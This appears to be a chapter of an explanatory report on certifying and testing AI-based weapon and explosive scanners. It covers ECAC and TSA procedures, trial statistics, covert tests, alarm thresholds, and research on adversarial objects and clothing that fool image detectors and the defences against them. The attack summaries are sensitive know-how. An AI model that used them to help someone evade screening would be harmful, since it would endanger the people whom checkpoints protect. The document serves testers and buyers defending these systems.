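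New hardware needs a full test, which ECAC (2025) describes in its answers to manufacturers' questions. The centre begins with a scoping test, a smaller version of the main one, to check whether the machine is worth the expense. If the machine falls short, the manufacturer may try once to fix it. A detailed statistical test then compares the machine with the standard. An exploratory phase records other things, such as how long a body scanner takes, which don't count towards the result. The manufacturer trains the centre's staff on the machine beforehand and must stay away during the test.

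The performance requirements are confidential, and a manufacturer has to ask its national authority for access. It receives provisional results only orally, with codes in place of threat names. The secrecy frustrates buyers but is justified, because a developer who knew exactly what the test contained could tune the software to it, and a pass would then mean very little.

ECAC sends the results to its 44 member states, and each decides for itself whether to approve the equipment. In the EU, a pass makes equipment automatically eligible for a marking called the EU Stamp. The European Commission's 2023 rules, which let software analyse images in place of a screener, also require the stamp, or a pending stamp, for installing prohibited-item software, except on equipment that a state approves through its own mechanism. The British government's *Aviation security screening approved equipment list*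 relies on tests in the UK and at centres that ECAC recognises.

Each pass covers one exact configuration. In July 2026 ECAC listed one version of SeeTrue's software, for use on two scanner models, and two versions of Smiths Detection's, for use on two variants of its own scanner. The entries even include the part numbers of the trays. The easiest check in the procedure is to compare the software version on the machine with the version on the list, and anyone running such a scanner can do it.

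The list includes only products that passed, so readers can't tell a product that failed from one that nobody has tested. Results don't expire, and an entry stays until its standard becomes obsolete. An approval can also turn out to be too permissive. From September 2024, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) required airports to restrict liquids to small containers at cabin-bag scanners that had already passed.

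Software updates get a lighter test. When a manufacturer changes only the detection software, the centre can run the new version on raw data saved from the full test of identical hardware. ECAC calls this a simulator re-test. Both versions analyse the same bags, so they are easy to compare. But the re-test will reveal a weakness introduced by the update only if one of the old bags happens to trigger it.

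### Certification in the United States

TSA's detection standards are classified too. Each sets a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), equipment designed to meet them goes first to the Transportation Security Laboratory, part of DHS, which measures detection under controlled conditions. TSA's own integration facility then checks requirements such as reliability and ease of maintenance. Finally, TSA runs units at selected airports to see how they perform in a realistic setting. The standards GAO reviewed took two to seven years to put into effect.

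The laboratory does reject some claims. Its director told AFCEA, a defence technology association, that companies may claim to detect certain explosives and an exhaustive review may find that they do not.

Buyers also need to check which threats a certificate covers. When Smiths Detection announced TSA certification for its prohibited-item software in August 2026, it said the certificate confirmed that the software meets TSA's most rigorous explosive detection standard for checkpoints. Buyers can't tell from that description how well the software finds knives.

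Neither ECAC's public description of its tests nor GAO's account of the American testing process includes a stage where testers look for ways to beat the particular machine, though the confidential methods may include one. European law comes close in one respect, because it requires an explosive detection system to raise an alarm on an item that prevents it from detecting explosives. The European Commission's published general principles for software that detects prohibited items contain no matching rule, though the detailed standard might.

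### How many trials are enough

Nobody outside these programmes can see their pass marks, but anyone can work out what a number of trials is worth. Suppose that a scanner has a true detection rate p and that testers run n threats through it. The chance that it finds every one is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(no misses) = pⁿ

To show that a scanner's detection rate is above 95 percent, a tester finds the smallest number of trials, n, at which a scanner with a 95 percent rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of detecting every threat. The 5 percent cutoff is a convention.

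0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

If a scanner misses nothing in 59 trials, that supports a detection rate of at least 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a rate of at least 99 percent takes 299 trials without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495, just under 0.05. The 95 percent confidence means that a scanner with a detection rate of 95 percent or lower would pass the 59-trial test less than one time in twenty. The chance that a scanner that passed has a detection rate above 95 percent is a different quantity, and it need not be 95 percent.

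Misses raise the number quickly.

| Detection rate to support | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Decent scanners will often fail a test that requires 59 detections in 59 trials. A scanner that detects 97 percent of threats will pass only 17 percent of the time, and one that detects 99 percent will pass 55 percent of the time. Testers can make the test fairer by running more trials and allowing a few misses, provided they fix both numbers before they start.

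Testers must also limit the number of attempts. A scanner that detects exactly 95 percent of threats has about a 5 percent chance of passing the test on a single try. If the vendor may try ten times and report the best run, the chance rises to 39 percent. ECAC guards against this by allowing only one fix after a failed scoping test.

Testers also have to vary the trials, because 59 scans of the same pistol in the same bag are closer to one trial than to 59. But if they divide 59 trials among four kinds of weapon, each kind gets about 15, and 15 trials without a miss support a detection rate of only 82 percent for that kind. A school concerned about knives therefore needs 59 trials with knives.

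### The bag that the sample leaves out

These calculations apply only if the threats in the test resemble the threats the scanner will face. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a scanner finds every weapon unless the contents of the bag lie in one unusual arrangement, which occurs in one randomly packed bag in 1,000. If testers pack 299 bags at random, there is a 74 percent chance that the arrangement never appears. If it never appears, they will correctly report a detection rate of at least 99 percent, since the true rate for randomly packed bags is 99.9 percent. But someone who has found the arrangement will use it every time, and the scanner will miss every weapon that person packs.

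Running more random trials would help little. Even a test of 3,000 bags would probably include the arrangement only about three times, and the scanner's overall result would still look excellent. X-Adv's objects came from a computer search for whatever confused a detector most, and testers who only pack bags at random would be very unlikely to find them.

So the laboratory needs a second kind of test, in which testers search for ways to make this product miss threats or raise false alarms at the alarm threshold the site will use. They get a stated amount of time and level of access, taken from the description of the attacker. The search can start on image files or a simulator, which is quicker and cheaper than packing bags. In their benchmark, Lian and colleagues compare every attack with clean versions of the same scenes and versions with random noise added. Testers of bags can do the same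 by also scanning each bag without the deception, and again with harmless clutter in its place. Otherwise they may attribute a miss to the deception when any full bag would have caused it.

Testers then need to confirm whatever the search finds in separate trials on the real scanner. Suppose they try 40 ideas, five times each, and the best one beats the scanner in four of its five tries. That idea came out on top partly by luck, so 80 percent probably overstates its true success rate. The testers should try it perhaps 60 more times with newly packed bags and report the success rate from those trials.

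If testers search for ways to deceive a scanner and find none, they cannot express that result as a percentage. They should report that they found no way through, along with who searched, what access they had and how many days they spent. The result is useful, but a better team or another month of testing might find a way. The report should stay within a small group, because a list of what deceives a scanner would help attackers.

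New data may make some of this development work easier. In July 2026 DHS released synthetic X-ray images that the company Cignal made to mirror the output of TSA's scanners. FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans* reports that equipment makers and outside AI developers can request the images, and that DHS wants them to reduce false alarms and improve accuracy. Limited access to realistic bag images has held back development, so the release helps smaller developers.

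The set contains only 250 images, though. Even if every image held a threat and a detector found them all, the result would support a detection rate of about 98.8 percent, and only for synthetic images like these. FedScoop's account doesn't mention deceptive images, and testers who want to test attacks will have to make their own.

### Trials at the site

A laboratory can't reproduce the people and belongings at a particular door. A school has instrument cases and laptops, a stadium has crowds arriving within half an hour, and the baggage at an airport changes with the season. A site trial therefore measures the false alarm rate on the people who come through, and checks the detection rate by sending test weapons through the same lane on the same days at the same threshold.

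The operator should write down the threshold setting and lock it throughout the trial, so nobody can pair a detection rate from one setting with a false alarm rate from another.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, alleged that Evolv had claimed without adequate support that its gates would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. The complaint used the Utica stabbing as an example. According to the FTC, the school raised the gates' sensitivity after the stabbing to catch more knives, and got a false alarm rate of 50 percent. Each claim might have been nearly true at some setting, but by the FTC's account the school couldn't have both at once.

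Evolv settled under an order that barred it from making unsupported claims about what its gates detect and gave certain school customers the option to cancel their contracts. The case concerned advertising, so it didn't produce a detection rate that other buyers could use.

No trial can show that a scanner detects every weapon. At 95 percent confidence, 59 trials without a miss support a detection rate of at least 95 percent, 299 support 99 percent, and 2,995 support 99.9 percent. A buyer who hears that a product detects every weapon can ask how many trials the vendor ran, with which weapons, at which setting, and who chose the bags. Airport rules don't apply to schools or concert halls, so there may be no government laboratory asking these questions for them.

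### Covert tests

Officers pay closer attention when they know a trial is under way, so the staff on duty are not told about a covert test. Someone poses as an ordinary passenger or visitor and tries to carry a test item through the checkpoint. This measures how the sensor, software, procedures and staff perform together.

The best-known results are from 2015, when ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 out of 70 tests in which investigators from DHS's Inspector General tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). With three detections in 70 attempts, the same kind of arithmetic puts the detection rate for such attempts below about 11 percent, even allowing for chance.

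ABC called the testers "Red Teams", a term for people who play the enemy, but Zenko writes in *How Not to Red Team* that they were auditors. He adds that the Inspector General, John Roth, told Congress they had no "specialized background or training". This makes the result worse, since skilled attackers might have got through even more easily. The tests also provide little evidence about adversarial examples, because these amateurs got through without using any.

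The 2015 result came before TSA began trying CT scanners for carry-on bags and before software that detects guns and knives reached checkpoints, so its 95 percent failure rate doesn't measure how checkpoints perform today.

Less is public about later tests. The Inspector General tested again in 2017, and *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* (Smith, 2017) reported that members of Congress called the findings disturbing but that the results stayed confidential. ABC News, citing an unnamed source, reported at the time that the failure rate was near 80 percent. In 2019 the Inspector General's office told Congress that it had run four covert tests since 2014 and was still finding "persistent and troubling problems", but it gave no failure rate in that passage (DHS OIG, 2019).

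TSA also runs its own covert tests but has had difficulty acting on the results. Another 2019 report, GAO's *Aviation Security*, drew on 26 covert tests that GAO staff observed. It recommended that TSA choose test scenarios according to risk, improve the quality of the results and set deadlines for addressing the weaknesses the tests expose. At a U.S. House hearing that year, a member cited GAO's finding that covert tests had identified nine vulnerabilities since 2015 and that TSA had formally resolved none of them by September 2018.

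An operator can avoid that outcome by deciding before the first test who will be responsible for fixing each failure and by what date. The testers should also record the step at which each failure happened. If the software never flagged the item, the vendor needs to improve the software, but if the software raised an alarm and the officer cleared the bag, retraining the model won't help. At a site that uses image on alarm only, this means saving the scans of all test bags, including those that raised no alarm. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the weapon was visible in the image.

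Covert tests outside airports carry an added risk. At a school door, for example, an armed officer may think the tester's realistic weapon is real. Someone in charge and the local police have to know the time and place of the test, and the test item has to be incapable of harming anyone.

### Testing again

A scanner that passed every test when new may not pass them a few years later. After the 2015 covert tests, DHS set up a team to deal with the weaknesses they exposed. The team sent a sample of explosives trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners from airports back to the Transportation Security Laboratory. GAO reports that some units of both types no longer met requirements, and that the detection rate of one trace detector had fallen far below the required level. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance.

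Nobody had noticed, even though staff routinely calibrate the equipment. To calibrate some baggage scanners, they send through a kit of items with known densities and check that the items appear correctly on the monitor. A machine that passes this check is working, but it may still have lost some of its ability to find explosives.

GAO made five recommendations in 2019, and its records list three as implemented as of February 2026. Two of those three concerned how TSA develops and documents its detection standards. For the third, TSA wrote a policy for checking deployed equipment, with reviews planned every two to three years. The recommendation that TSA document how risk affects its decisions about which airports get equipment remains open.

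The other open recommendation matters most here because it asks TSA to carry out the checks its policy describes. TSA can't use live explosives or simulants to test machines at airports, so it measures the performance of their components. GAO acknowledged notable progress but was still concerned that TSA might not be collecting enough test data and that it lacked specific plans for body scanners and CT systems. In February 2026, TSA told GAO that it had developed and carried out an image quality test for the body scanners and had a test plan for detecting wear in CT systems. GAO is waiting to assess the results.

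Measuring image quality is sensible and will probably reveal a worn sensor. It can't reveal a weakness in the software, because a deceived detector would misread even a sharp image. Weapons are easier to test than explosives because a site can send an unloaded gun or a knife through its own lane, with the precautions a covert test needs, and see whether the alarm sounds.

Software updates need their own test, however small the vendor says the change is. The operator keeps a set of saved scans, if the product allows it, and a set of physical test bags, and runs both through the old and new versions at the threshold in use. The operator then compares the results bag by bag, because an unchanged total can hide new weaknesses. Suppose both versions miss 10 of 200 threats, but the new one finds six that the old one missed and misses six that the old one found. The site then has six new weaknesses,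 although its detection rate is still 95 percent.

The test set should include every deception found in earlier searches, since an update can undo a fix without anyone noticing. It should also include new ones, because the vendor may have trained the new version on the known deceptions, and a detector trained on 50 tricks may still fail on another. After a major update, testers should spend some of their time searching for new ways to deceive the scanner.

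## Choosing defences against deception

Defences against deception can be added to the detection software, which usually only the vendor can change, or to the checkpoint around it. Software defences add little work or delay because officers follow the same procedures, but an attacker who studies them may find a way round them. Checkpoint defences take staff time and lengthen queues, but most still work when the software gets an image wrong.

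### Three ways to harden a detector

Liu and colleagues tried three countermeasures to their own attack, X-Adv. The simplest was data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. They pasted one to four plain patches at random into each copy to teach the detector to find blades among unfamiliar clutter. The attack had cut the DOAM detector's mAP from 74.1 to 23.1. After training with the patched images, DOAM scored 46.7 under attack, recovering nearly half of the loss, and 73.9 on clean images, almost the same as before.

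The recovery was uneven. For the kind of blade that the attack had hidden best, average precision rose only from 4 to 17, compared with 41 on clean images. An operator who doesn't ask for results by weapon type could miss such a gap in the overall average.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training itself. The computer attacks the detector in its current state, adds the attacked images to the training set with their correct labels, adjusts the detector to get them right, and repeats. In symbols, it seeks the model settings θ that achieve

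min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the change the attacker makes, L the size of the detector's error, and E the average over the training images. The inner part finds the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the detector to reduce the damage.

Adversarial training on X-Adv's objects was the strongest of the three countermeasures. The SSD detector had scored 19.2 under X-Adv. After this training, an SSD-based detector scored 53.5 when attacked with objects that differed from the training ones, but this was still 20 points below its score of 73.5 on clean images.

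Training with the formula protects a detector only against the kinds of change δ that the training included. Liu and colleagues also trained a detector on a generic attack that slightly alters every pixel in the image. Under X-Adv, this detector's average precision was 20.2 for one kind of blade and 5.3 for another, compared with 55.8 and 57.8 for the detector trained on X-Adv's objects. The generic training gave little protection because X-Adv makes large changes to a small part of the image.

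The same was true outside X-ray imaging. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) found that conventional adversarial training had limited effect against physical attacks on face and stop-sign recognition, and that training on a model of such attacks worked much better. A vendor that says its product has had adversarial training should therefore be able to name the attacks used in that training.

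### A classifier that ranks well and decides badly

The third countermeasure left the detector unchanged and added a separate classifier to spot images containing attack objects. Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on images from a different attack method and tested it on X-Adv. Across four tests, its AUC (area under the curve) was between 96.5 and 98.9 out of 100, but its accuracy was only 57 to 77 percent.

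AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Accuracy is the share of images the classifier labels correctly at a particular cut-off.

Suppose that 100 clean images score between 0.01 and 0.10, and 100 attacked images score between 0.15 and 0.45. Every attacked image scores higher than every clean one, so the AUC is a perfect 100. But with a cut-off of 0.50, the classifier calls all 200 images clean and is right half the time. A cut-off of 0.12 would make it right every time. The classifier in the study probably had a milder form of this problem, since an unfamiliar attack can produce lower scores than the attack it was trained on.

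An operator could set the cut-off using harmless bags alone, for instance at the score that only 1 percent of them exceed. This needs no examples of the attack, but it can fail even when the AUC is high. If 2 percent of clean images scored above every attacked image and the rest scored below, the AUC would still be 98, but a cut-off that flagged 1 percent of clean images would catch no attacks. The useful figure is the share of attacked bags that the classifier flags at a false alarm rate the site can tolerate.

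### When the attacker knows about the defence

All of these results come from testing a new defence against a fixed attack, and a defence can look strong in that test because nobody has tried to get round it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a harder test, the adaptive attack, which the attacker builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can build a new attack.

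To hide a threat from the detector alone, an attacker needs an altered scan x′ whose score f(x′) is below the alarm threshold t. If the defender adds a classifier that spots attacks, with its own score g and cut-off s, the attacker also needs g(x′) < s. That search is harder, but the same methods can carry it out, because the classifier is usually another neural network with weaknesses of its own.

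Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for spotting adversarial examples and broke all of them. Many failed even against an attacker who didn't know about them. By 2025 adaptive attacks had beaten more than 50 defences published at leading machine learning conferences, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Developers can retrain a detector on images that fool both it and the model it protects. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) reports that this significantly improved detection of adaptive attacks on two standard collections of small photographs, but those photographs are very different from scans of packed suitcases.

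The clearest recent evidence comes from tests of camera-based detectors. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed clothes with patterns designed to hide the wearer from a person detector. One pattern was designed against an undefended detector, another against an adversarially trained detector, and a third against three detectors jointly. The researchers filmed two actors turning in circles in the clothes and counted the frames in which the detector failed to find the person with a confidence above 0.5.

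| Detector's defence | Clothes designed on the undefended detector | Clothes designed on the adversarially trained detector | Clothes designed on three detectors jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 68% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 77% | 65% |
| Smoothing areas of abrupt change | 28% | 79% | 83% |
| Filtering areas of dense detail | 25% | 51% | 70% |

Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 96 percent to 5 percent, but clothes designed with that defence in mind succeeded 77 percent of the time. A vendor who ran only the first test could truthfully report the drop to 5 percent. Clothes designed jointly against two defended detectors fooled each of nine, including those two, at least 65 percent of the time. An attacker may therefore not need to know which defence a site has chosen.

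The result doesn't predict how a hardened X-ray detector would perform against an adaptive attack. Clothes give an attacker much more room than a small object in a bag does, and the adversarial training in this experiment used faint noise over whole images rather than printed patterns. But the result does mean that the 53.5 in Liu and colleagues' test should be accompanied by a figure for objects designed to fool the hardened detector itself.

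Better-matched training helps even against attackers who adapt. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on images that combined small, strong patches with faint noise over the whole picture. The detector's average precision for finding people was 60.2 and 56.4 against two kinds of adversarial clothing not included in the training, and on one of them it beat the best earlier defence by 29.7 points. Adversarial training used to be very slow because it attacks every image repeatedly, but Li and colleagues reuse calculations between steps, so their method needs about as much computation as ordinary training.

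Some defences are too slow for a checkpoint. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences using 13 attacks on 11 detectors. Two of the best defences restored average precision from about 31 to between 76 and 77, but one took about 30 seconds per image and the other 71 milliseconds. If a lane has 20 seconds for each bag, the slower defence would need several computers to keep up, and each bag would still wait about 30 seconds.

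The slow defence also had a lower worst-case average precision, 41 compared with 56 for the faster one, although the two were almost equal on average. An attacker would look for that worst case. For the same reason, testers who try several attacks should count the defence as having failed on a bag if any attack succeeds. Three attacks that each succeed on 30 percent of bags could together succeed on 90 percent if each works on different bags.

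Zheng and colleagues also found that the best method for locating adversarial patches was not the best at restoring detection. A vendor's figure for how often its software spots tampering is therefore a poor guide to how often it finds the weapon. Adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the defences in the study, although defences that used complex or partly random models were relatively resistant.

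Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no change within stated limits can alter the result, so attackers could not get around them without exceeding those limits. Li and colleagues say that current methods work only for very small changes and need slow calculations, so they are not yet practical for a busy screening lane.

A poor adaptive test can be as misleading as none. *Obfuscated Gradients* calls for every defence proposal to include an attempt at an adaptive attack, which is one that takes the defence into account. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) gives a way to check whether the attempt was serious. An adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defence. If a vendor's report shows the two doing equally well, the most likely explanation is a badly designed adaptive attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025)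 warns that any certification based on flawed robustness tests may itself be invalid.

A claim that a detector is "robust" also needs checking, because it may not refer to deception. Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) report in *CRaFT-XDet* that their X-ray detector found 93.9 percent of threats when its only task was to decide whether a threat was present, and they describe its generalisation across scanners as robust. Such generalisation is valuable because detectors often get worse on a new machine, but it isn't evidence that the detector resists deliberate deception.

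### Hardening that causes false alarms

Adversarial training can wrongly teach a person detector that the adversarial pattern itself means a person is there. This can happen because, in the usual training, the pattern always appears on a person and the correct label is always "person". Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) called this a shortcut in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* and measured it by showing detectors the pattern with nobody wearing it.

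A detector trained by an existing method, AT-Mix, reported a person in 46.9 percent of these images. Huang and colleagues' method matches each attacked person with a clean image of the same person, and also trains on bare patterns labelled as containing nobody. It cut the false alarm rate to 7.3 percent. It also detected people under attack more accurately, with an average precision of 82.3 on one set of test images, 11.1 points above the strongest alternative. In physical tests, its false alarm rate was 1.8 percent.

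If a weapon scanner learned this kind of shortcut, a defence against hiding attacks would expose it to false-alarm attacks. Someone who learned which attack objects the scanner had trained on could set off an alarm by putting a similar harmless object in an ordinary bag. The shortcut may be weaker in X-ray images, where the training labels mark the weapon and not the attack object. But every training image in Liu and colleagues' published dataset shows at least one prohibited item, so if a developer adds attack objects to those images alone, the training data will include no examples of such an object in a harmless bag.

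None of these studies measured how hardening an X-ray detector changes its alarms on attack objects alone, but a buyer can ask for this test. It involves scanning bags that contain attack objects but no weapon, before and after hardening, at the site's own alarm threshold. Some of the alarms may be welcome, because an object built to deceive the scanner deserves a search. Alarms on ordinary belongings that look similar matter more, so the trial should include those belongings too.

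Hardening a detector also adds administrative work. Retraining produces a new software version, which needs its own approval where rules require one and must be retested everywhere else.

### More views of the same bag

An attack that works on one flat image may fail on another image of the same bag. CT scanners, and machines that take X-rays from several directions, force the attacker to deceive the software from every angle that affects the result. These scanners are most useful against deceptions designed for a single view.

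This benefit depends on how the software combines the views. If one suspicious view is enough for an alarm, the attacker has to deceive every view, but each added view also brings more false alarms. If the software averages the views, a strong deception in some may outweigh a clear picture in another. X-Adv didn't include CT, so how large the benefit is there is unknown.

New scanners are expensive, and TSA doesn't expect to finish installing CT for more than two decades. A site that already has a flat X-ray machine could turn a random sample of bags and scan them again. In X-Adv's physical test, rearranging the contents of the box restored much of the detectors' performance, which suggests that a second scan could expose an attack tuned to one arrangement. Liu and colleagues didn't test rescanning as a defence, and it would do less against an attack designed to work from many angles. Each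 bag in the sample would need another trip along the belt and an officer's time to turn it.

### A sensor that works on a different principle

A second sensor helps most when whatever deceives the first doesn't affect the second. Dual-energy X-ray machines don't meet this condition. Measuring a bag at two energies gives more information about its materials, but the X-rays at both energies pass through the same objects.

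Even sensors that measure different things can fail together. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports clothing that evaded detectors combining ordinary and thermal cameras. The tests covered several ways of combining the two, in simulation and in the physical world. In those systems, a trained model combines both signals, and an attacker can design clothing to fool that model.

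Separate devices that make separate decisions are harder to beat. A traditional metal detector responds to metal and has no trained model of what a gun looks like, so a trick that exploits a neural network's weaknesses doesn't work on it. An explosives trace detector looks for chemical residue, and an object that only changes the X-ray image doesn't remove that residue. Neither device finds every threat, because a metal detector won't find one with no metal in it and a trace detector won't find a knife.

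The operator also has to decide what happens when the two devices disagree. Suppose each has a false alarm rate of 5 percent and their false alarms are independent. If staff search a bag when either device alarms, they will search 9.75 percent of harmless bags, and an attacker has to beat both devices. If they search only when both alarm, they will search 0.25 percent of harmless bags, but an attacker who beats either device gets through. The second rule makes the checkpoint easier to deceive than either device alone, though it is tempting when the queue is long.

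A second sensor can also limit false-alarm attacks. When X-ray software mistakes a harmless bag's contents for an explosive, a trace test gives officers independent evidence before they consider clearing a terminal. This test is needed only after such an alarm, whereas using a second sensor on everyone takes much more time. A school that puts a metal detector behind Evolv's gates, for example, gives up much of the convenience it paid for.

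### Limits on access to equipment and software

Keeping scanners and detection software out of private hands makes it harder for attackers to practise and hardly inconveniences travellers. Vendors and operators can track retired machines, restrict copies of the software, and keep detailed scores off publicly visible screens. An attacker who can see the score can tell when a change has helped, even if the alarm still sounds, whereas an on/off light reveals much less.

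Some evidence suggests that limiting attackers to a model's outputs matters more in the physical world than on a computer. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested altered images digitally, then printed them and scanned them back in. Under one black-box attack, where the attacker sees only the model's outputs, the models' accuracy was 39.6 points higher after printing and scanning than in the digital test. Under one white-box attack, where the attacker can see inside the model, it was only about 4 points higher.

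Restricted access isn't enough on its own, because the same study found that every model it tested was somewhat vulnerable to transferred attacks. Election systems are also very different from baggage scanners, so the size of the effect may not be the same.

Independent testers need the same access to a scanner that a skilled attacker wants, so a vendor that refuses to let outsiders examine its product also prevents the adaptive tests that would show whether its defences work. It is better to give named testers controlled access, with a written agreement on who sees the results. This does not lengthen queues, but somebody has to manage the agreements and keep track of the machines.

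### Random searches and a second look

A hand search doesn't depend on the model, the image or the sensor. Officers who search a random sample of the bags that raised no alarm can therefore catch a weapon however well someone has hidden it from the software. A computer should choose the bags, since a regular visitor may learn whom an officer tends to pick.

Officers could instead view a random sample of the images that the software passed. This works against an attack like X-Adv, but not against one that falsifies the image itself, like the one Dorje and colleagues simulated.

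The two measures use staff time very differently. Suppose that 1,000 bags an hour raise no alarm, that viewing an image takes 8 seconds and reveals 80 percent of hidden weapons, and that a hand search takes 3 minutes and finds 95 percent. (These figures are invented, and a site should substitute its own.)

| Measure | Staff time per hour | Chance of catching one weapon hidden from the software |
|---|---|---|
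| View every unalarmed image | 133 minutes | 80% |
| View 10% of unalarmed images | 13 minutes | 8% |
| Search 10% of unalarmed bags | 300 minutes | 9.5% |
| Search 2% of unalarmed bags | 60 minutes | 1.9% |

On these assumptions, viewing a tenth of the images catches about four times as many hidden weapons as searching one bag in 50, and takes less than a quarter of the staff time. Searches are still useful because they catch what an image can't show. A site with CT or X-ray images might spend most of its staff time viewing them and still do a few searches. A school with walk-through gates may have no images to view, in which case it has to rely on searches or a second sensor.

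None of the samples in the table gives much protection against a single attempt, but they give more against someone who has to come back. If each visit carries a 2 percent chance of discovery, the chance of being discovered at least once in 35 visits is about 51 percent (1 − 0.98³⁵). Someone testing the checkpoint before a real attempt runs the 2 percent risk only on visits with a weapon, because searchers have nothing to find when the person rehearses with harmless items.

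Officers can look at the sampled images after the bags have gone, which delays no one. Any weapon would already be inside, but if an officer spotted it, the site would learn that its scanner had missed it and could warn others that use the same software. Holding the sampled bags until an officer has looked is safer and slows only those passengers. Real weapons are so rare that most samples will contain none, so testers should send through some bags containing test weapons and check whether the officers find them.

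Liu and colleagues proposed technical countermeasures, but they also advised the airport they contacted to pay attention to its use of human inspectors. An airport that adopts image-on-alarm-only screening can keep part of the protection inspectors provide by setting aside time for officers to view a sample of the images that raise no alarm. It needs to include that time in the staffing plan before the software goes live, because reducing staff is one of the main reasons to adopt the software.

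## Setting the alarm threshold when almost nobody carries a weapon

The staff who resolve alarms also carry out random searches and second looks. The alarm threshold largely determines how many alarms they have to resolve and how many weapons the software misses. Where almost nobody carries a weapon, a threshold that looks sensible in a laboratory can produce thousands of false alarms for each weapon found.

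### What a lower threshold buys

In the backpack example, the knife scored 0.83, the pen scored 0.64 and the threshold was 0.60. Raising the threshold to 0.70 stops the alarm on the pen and still catches that knife, but the scanner will now miss other knives that score between 0.60 and 0.70. The scores of harmless and dangerous objects overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

A simple model shows how the trade works. Suppose that the scores of harmless people follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of armed people follow the same curve shifted upwards by a distance d′. For a threshold t, the false alarm rate F and the detection rate D are

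F = 1 − Φ(t)

D = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below z. A scanner with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent has t at about 2.05 and d′ at about 3.34. The table keeps d′ fixed and moves only the threshold, from strict to lax, for a million people of whom ten are armed.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Weapons found, of 10 | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra weapon found, compared with the row above |
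|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 35% | 3.5 | 100 | |
| 0.1% | 60% | 6.0 | 1,000 | 370 |
| 1% | 84% | 8.4 | 10,000 | 3,600 |
| 2% | 90% | 9.0 | 20,000 | 17,700 |
| 5% | 95% | 9.5 | 50,000 | 55,000 |
| 10% | 98% | 9.8 | 100,000 | 196,000 |

Real scores are rarely this regular, but the last column usually follows this pattern. The first weapons take few searches to find because they score far above almost all harmless items, and each further weapon takes more. Raising the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 5 percent finds about half a weapon more per million people and adds 30,000 searches, which take 1,000 hours of staff time at two minutes each.

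An operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as the extra weapons found are worth the extra false alarms. The best threshold depends on what an alarm leads to and how common weapons are, so a vendor's default setting can't be right for every site. A school where staff respond to an alarm by glancing into a bag can tolerate many more false alarms than an airport that might clear a terminal. If 100 people in the million were armed instead of ten, every figure in the last column would fall to a tenth, and the operator should set a lower threshold on the same scanner.

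After the school in Utica raised its gates' sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose from about 25 percent to 50 percent, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*, which cites the FTC's court filing. There is no public figure for how many more knives the gates then caught, so outsiders can't judge whether the change was an improvement overall. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting aimed at knives. The FTC says the company told customers that the gates would still miss some knives, false alarms would increase, and schools might need more staff. Blad notes that Evolv settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.

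Sites can also cut false alarms without changing the threshold by keeping the items that often cause them out of the scan. Evolv advised schools to add conveyor belts and have staff divert harmless items by hand. In its complaint, the FTC objected that this makes the gates more like the cheaper metal detectors they were supposed to improve on. It also shifts work to whoever has to check the diverted items, and the resulting alarm rate depends on the procedure as much as on the software.

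### Ten armed people in a million

In the 2 percent row of the table, the scanner flags nine of the ten armed people and 2 percent of the 999,990 harmless people, or about 20,000. Staff therefore face about 20,009 alarms, of which nine are real, or roughly one in 2,200.

Many people who hear "90 percent detection and 2 percent false alarms" would expect an alarm to be right most of the time. They have left out the base rate. If b is the base rate, then

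share of alarms that are real = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

When threats are very rare, the share of alarms that are real is close to bD/F, where b is the fraction of people who are armed, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate. Halving F roughly doubles this share. Doubling the number of armed people would too, although the scanner would be no better.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common threats are, even when the detection and false alarm rates stay the same. In the 1,000-bag test described earlier, a tenth of the bags held a threat, and 67 percent of the alarms were correct. If only one bag in 100,000 held a threat, the same scanner, with the same 90 percent detection rate and 5 percent false alarm rate, would be correct about once in 5,600 alarms. A vendor's figure for "the share of our alarms that were correct" is therefore meaningless without the mix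 of bags that produced it.

In the model above, raising the threshold until even half of the alarms were real would leave the scanner detecting only about 7 percent of weapons.

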